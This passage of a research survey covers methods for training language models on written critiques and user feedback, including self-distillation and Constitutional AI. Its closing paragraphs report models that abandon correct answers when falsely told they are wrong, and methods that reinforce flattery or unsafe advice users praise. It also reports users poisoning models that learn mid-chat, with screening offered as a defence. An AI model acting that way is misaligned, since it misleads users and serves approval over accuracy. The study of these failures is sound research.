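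Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. It stayed below the researchers' target, the score of an ideal model that uses all the feedback successfully. The best models finished 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is a handful of problems.

OpenAI's o4-mini then sorted the errors that the two versions of Claude still made on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and version, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to the solver failing to act on a clear and accurate critique, and most of the rest to flawed critiques. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels.

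Jiang and colleagues call this failure resistance to feedback, but a model that understands a critique and lacks the skill to carry it out would fail in the same way. Some of their results suggest a lack of skill. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got past 20% on the base-16 version. The critiques were also less reliable for base 16, though the researchers lowered the target to allow for this. Other results look more like resistance. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options already shown to be wrong, even though trying each option in turn would eventually have succeeded.

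The researchers could not find the cause. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would improve, and neither did the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the solver generate 25 answers and discard any it had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

### Remarks from users

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied shorter and more casual critiques. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version swapped cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a piece of logic. Gemini also wrote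 replies like those a user might type, such as "You forgot to import json."

The researchers also collected 1,000 examples of real users objecting to an answer, after filtering out objections based on personal taste. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every answer twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

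| Answers revised | Model | Resolved without the remark | Resolved with the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The result on planted errors is more reliable than the one on real conversations. When humans checked the judge's decisions, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but only 0.24 for the real conversations. The real-user test also favours the revisions made with the remark, because it measures whether the new answer does what the user wanted, and only those revisions were made with that request available.

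On a smaller sample of planted errors, the researchers varied how much information the remark contained. A remark that explained the fix had raised the large model's success rate by about 9 points. One that only identified the problem raised it by about 6 points, and one that only said the answer was wrong raised it by about 3. For the small model, the gains were about 32, 17 and 10 points. More informative remarks helped both models more, as expected from the information argument.

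The large model's 95.6% success rate is compatible with the plateaus that Jiang and colleagues found. A model can add a missing import as soon as a critique points it out, but after a wrong step in a competition problem it still has to solve the rest, and in the Jiang study the critique could not include the answer.

### Who writes the critique

Human critiques are expensive, so several groups have tried using models to write them. In the 2023 programming study, InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the refinements, and the resulting models scored 19% and 25%, no better than CodeGen without this training. Using more exercises, up to 200, helped only modestly.

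Chen and colleagues inspected 50 critiques from InstructGPT and 50 from human annotators. InstructGPT's critiques covered an average of 1.1 bugs, compared with 1.8 for the human ones. Of InstructGPT's critiques, 14% identified nothing to correct and 8% were irrelevant. One faulty program was supposed to add a count to the end of each group of numbers, turning (2, 7) into (2, 7, 2), but it produced ((2, 7), 2). InstructGPT's critique was "The function works as intended," while a human annotator explained that the program had to unpack the group first.

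This comparison was uneven because the researchers had checked the human critiques and removed incorrect ones, and had changed the refiner along with the critic. The later runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as refiners kept the human critiques and did much better than InstructGPT, but those refiners were also more capable. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) better isolates the effect of the critiques, because GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both conditions. Replacing GPT-4's own critiques with those of human programmers made its repairs succeed 1.58 times as often. Of 80 critiques from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were inaccurate, compared with 7 of the human ones.

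Model-written critiques had more success in reducing harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Anthropic that starts much like ILF. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a standard instruction to identify anything harmful in its answer. The model writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, then revises the answer to advise against it. The critique and revision can repeat several times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a short written list. The researchers finetune a model on the final revisions, then continue with reinforcement learning on comparisons also made by a model.

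Bai and colleagues found that writing a critique before revising made answers less harmful than revising directly. People still supplied about ten general principles, in place of feedback on individual answers. Such principles probably suit harmfulness better than programming, because the same question about harm applies to every answer, while each faulty program has its own bug that the critic has to find.

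Critics can also improve with training. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model, without human supervision, to write critiques that help a second, fixed model correct its programs. The critiques raised pass rates for that second model and for stronger ones. Repeated rounds of critique and revision more than doubled results in the best case, a relative improvement of 106.1%. This approach needs a reliable way to tell whether a revision worked. Unit tests provide one for code, but summaries have no equivalent.

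Without such a test, a model may overlook the errors for which it most needs a critique. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took planted errors that the large model had fixed only with the user's remark, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the revisions made with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. They also had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of revisions by the small model, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without the remark, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the remark. The researchers tested how well models judge revisions, not how well they write critiques, and they trained no models. But if models also miss these errors when writing critiques, human critiques will be most valuable for the errors models cannot see, and an AI judge comparing the resulting revisions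 will tend to underrate those critiques.

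## Training a model to answer as if it had already read the critique

Most of the methods published in 2025 and 2026 use self-distillation. They train a model to reproduce, without extra information (here, a critique), what the same model predicts when it has that information. ILF trains a policy to copy whole refinements, whereas self-distillation can keep the model's original answer and use the critique to decide which words in that answer should become more or less likely.

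### One model in two roles

Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO, and the model begins its answer with "Well". The user objects that they wanted one word. The training program adds this objection to the prompt and runs the same model over its old answer again. The model doesn't write anything new. At each position, the program records how probable the model now considers each possible next token. Researchers call the model that has the objection in its prompt the self-teacher, and the model without it the student. These invented figures show how the objection might change the first token:

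| First token | Student | Self-teacher | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Well" | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.7 |
| "YES" | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.6 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.4 |

The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the self-teacher's probability divided by the student's. Training pushes "Well" down strongly and raises "YES".

A single score for the whole answer does not show which token was at fault. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning and the usual baseline in this research, has the model answer each question several times and gives every token in an answer the same credit: the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. If every answer in the group fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

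The log-ratio depends on how the model interprets the critique. If the model misreads it, training will raise and lower the probabilities of the wrong tokens.

### Learning from program errors

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned this idea into a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its loss adds up the KL divergence between student and self-teacher over the positions t in an answer:

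loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the question, y₍<t₎ is the part of the model's own answer before position t, and f is the feedback. In the example above, the first token contributes about 1.2 nats if we group all other possible tokens into one. The contribution falls to zero once the student's probabilities match the self-teacher's. Each update holds the self-teacher fixed, because otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

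The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if the model had already written one for the same problem. No person or model wrote critiques, but SDPO still needs tests to produce the messages and identify the correct programs.

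| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Finetuning on the self-teacher's successful programs | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. The third method resembles ILF because the self-teacher writes the refined programs and the tests select which ones to keep. Its low score is some evidence against training a model to copy whole answers, but the comparison is imperfect. The third method's training programs all came from the self-teacher as it was before training, while SDPO collected fresh feedback throughout.

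Hübotter and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback separately. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct programs alone and 48.3% with both, so adding error messages to correct programs raised accuracy by almost six points. In another test, they averaged the log-ratios in each answer into a single score, which still beat GRPO but worked less well than separate values for each token.

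SDPO can also train on one hard problem until the model solves it. The researchers chose nine problems on which 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, keeping only those that at least one of the tested methods could solve. To reach a 22% chance of finding a solution, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a long conversation containing the feedback. Within 2,750 attempts, it found solutions 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for the conversation. On most of these problems, the initial self-teacher never wrote a correct program, so the gains came from many small updates rather than from reading the feedback once.

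Weak models benefit less because they are worse at using feedback in their prompts. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To address this, Hübotter and colleagues mixed the two methods' credits, which helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. The self-teacher can also deteriorate. When it was always the latest version of the student, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Keeping the self-teacher close to the original model raised the peak to 50.6%.

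### Whether the signal lands on the mistake

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the log-ratio falls where the reasoning goes wrong. They collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and had other AI models mark the sentences with errors. They compared the log-ratio just after the first error with its usual level in the correct text before the error. The table gives the difference for Qwen3-1.7B, in standard deviations of the log-ratio in the correct text. Negative numbers mean that training would discourage what the model wrote at the error.

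| What the self-teacher reads | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| The model's own critique | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

GPT-5.2 and the small model saw the same correct solution when writing their critiques. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes reasoning, which a model doesn't do when it only assigns probabilities to an existing answer. To fix this, they have a model write a critique first and then give that critique to the self-teacher.

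The remedy depends on a good critic. GPT-5.2's critiques quoted a sentence at or near a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while Qwen3-1.7B's did so in about 20%. A larger model, Olmo-3-32B, produced a clearer signal from its own critiques on mathematics, but almost no signal on the puzzles. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the same remedy, reporting that self-distillation deteriorated when the self-teacher had raw feedback and no successful attempts, and that having the self-teacher first explain the failure recovered much of the lost performance.

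The wording of a critique matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that a remark such as "This step is correct" could lower the probability of the step it endorsed. The self-teacher shifted probability to other phrasings because its prompt didn't contain the step's exact words. They therefore told the critic to copy the correct steps word for word and rewrite the first wrong one.

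With these critiques, Qwen3-1.7B answered 35.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 30.6% when the self-teacher read a reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers reported each method's best result from several points in training. The critic had also seen the reference solution, so its feedback was closer to an ILF refinement than to an ordinary remark.

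### Second attempts, and predicting the critique

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, stayed closer to ILF. Their model answers a question, reads a critique and writes a second answer. Training then changes the probability of that second answer given the question alone. Each second answer gets a weight:

weight = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers

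Suppose one of four first answers is right, so their average reward is 0.25. A correct second answer then has a weight of +0.75, and a wrong one has a weight of −0.25, so training makes the wrong one less likely. If the critiques made all the second answers correct, comparing them only with one another would give them all a weight of zero. Training the model to copy only the correct ones, as ILF did with programs, uses weights of 1 and 0 and performed worse in the researchers' tests.

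*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) points out two drawbacks of training on second answers. Each example requires another generation, and the student trains on an answer that the critique does not describe.

Song and colleagues' other method trains the model to write the critique itself. It adds this term to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts:

loss = − log π(critique | question, answer)

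Early in training, most answers may fail, so rewards carry little information. The critique gives the model a target for every word, even in a failed answer. The researchers' theoretical analysis suggests that these targets teach the model useful distinctions that rare rewards would miss, though the analysis relies on a simplified model and a fixed set of answers.

A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the critiques, and the learner was Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods still needed a reward. For puzzles and mathematics, it came from checking the answer, and for creative writing, it came from a model's rating. The table shows first answers, written without a critique. LitBench scores run from 1 to 10, and the other scores are percentages.

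| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts, with critiques | Training on second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In these tests, putting critiques in the prompt during reinforcement learning did not improve first answers over plain GRPO. The model could learn to revise well without improving its first attempt. The new methods raised scores most on the puzzles, where the test closely resembled the training data, and by only two to four points on MATH500.

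When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that only marked the answer correct or incorrect, training on second answers worked less well. This is good evidence that the content of critiques helps. But the critic was almost 30 times the learner's size, so some of the benefit may have come from the critic's knowledge of the problems.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same combination to agents that use tools. A tool returns the result of an action, such as a customer's order details, and the agent has to work out whether the action was a mistake. On simulated customer service tasks, SDPO raised the success rate of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only from 27.2% to 30.4%. Adding success labels and information about the correct outcome to the feedback lowered the rate to 22.5%.

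Their remedy is to train the model both to match the self-teacher and to predict what the tools will return. In their system, adding the prediction task raised the self-teacher's success rate from 30.1% to 46.7% and the student's from 29.4% to 38.7%. GRPO, which had access to rewards, reached 33.3%. Training on prediction without self-distillation gave a success rate of 20.1%, lower than the untrained model's.

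A better self-teacher does not guarantee a better student. When Guo and colleagues put less weight on prediction, their self-teacher succeeded 49.1% of the time, but its student succeeded only 36.5% of the time. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports a similar gap in agents that search for information. The self-teacher was often stronger, but the student did not reliably catch up, and its searches came to follow templates that depended little on the question.

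### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* describes a different approach, the feedback-conditional policy. Training puts the critique before the question and teaches the model to reproduce the answer that received it. The user then puts praise before a new question, and the model writes an answer that would fit the praise. Ideally, the trained model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule:

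P(answer | question, critique) ∝ P₀(answer | question) × P(critique | question, answer)

Suppose the starting model, P₀, gives a concise answer 20% of the time, and a critic describes 90% of the concise answers and 5% of the others as "clear and concise". With that praise in the prompt, the share of concise answers should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%.

Training on bad answers is useful because it teaches the model what criticism refers to. On MATH500, the trained model scored 68.5% with full praise in its prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. In a further stage, the model answers new questions with praise in the prompt, receives fresh critiques of those answers, and trains on them.

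OpenAI's GPT-5-nano wrote all the critiques. After both stages, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, up from 27.0% and about level with GRPO's 38.4%. Despite the paper's title, the researchers still used scores. They used correctness to choose one right and one wrong answer for each training question, and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as praise.

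Praise for conciseness led the model to write shorter answers, which received more praise for brevity and became shorter still, while training grew unstable. Removing praise about length stopped the answers from shrinking. The method also worked with casual critiques written in the style of ordinary users, though average accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer.

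### Learning from what users type next

Users give feedback without being asked when they correct the model or repeat an instruction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to such messages. The self-teacher reads the user's next message, and its log-ratios show which parts of the previous answer to encourage or discourage. When the user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" had strongly negative log-ratios. The log-ratios were close to zero when the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4.

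The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. People wrote all the feedback, and training used no scores, tests or comparisons. But an earlier project had selected these conversations for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes, and kept only about 3% of a larger collection. The table compares the selected conversations with a random sample of the same size, using Qwen3-8B.

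| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest and varied between models, but they came from data that most developers discard. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on mathematics and code. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn from remarks about its own answers. When the researchers finetuned Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit must have come from the follow-up messages rather than the answers.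 The study did not include RLHF, so it cannot show whether models learn more from follow-up messages than from preference comparisons.

In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to write summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual text. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, so real people might not adapt or agree as consistently.

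A model that learns from users' critiques also learns from the mistaken ones. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. A self-teacher that responded to criticism this way would lower the probability of correct answers, and training would make the model less likely to give them in later conversations, even when nobody had objected.

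Users may also reward harmful behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases the reward the user privately assigns to answers. The method will therefore tend to reinforce flattery or unsafe advice if the user values them.

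The researchers acknowledge that the log-ratio cannot distinguish honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets users' messages, but they did not test this. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) showed that users can corrupt models that keep learning during a chat. It also offers some evidence for a different safeguard, screening messages before the model learns from them, which flagged every attack in its tests.
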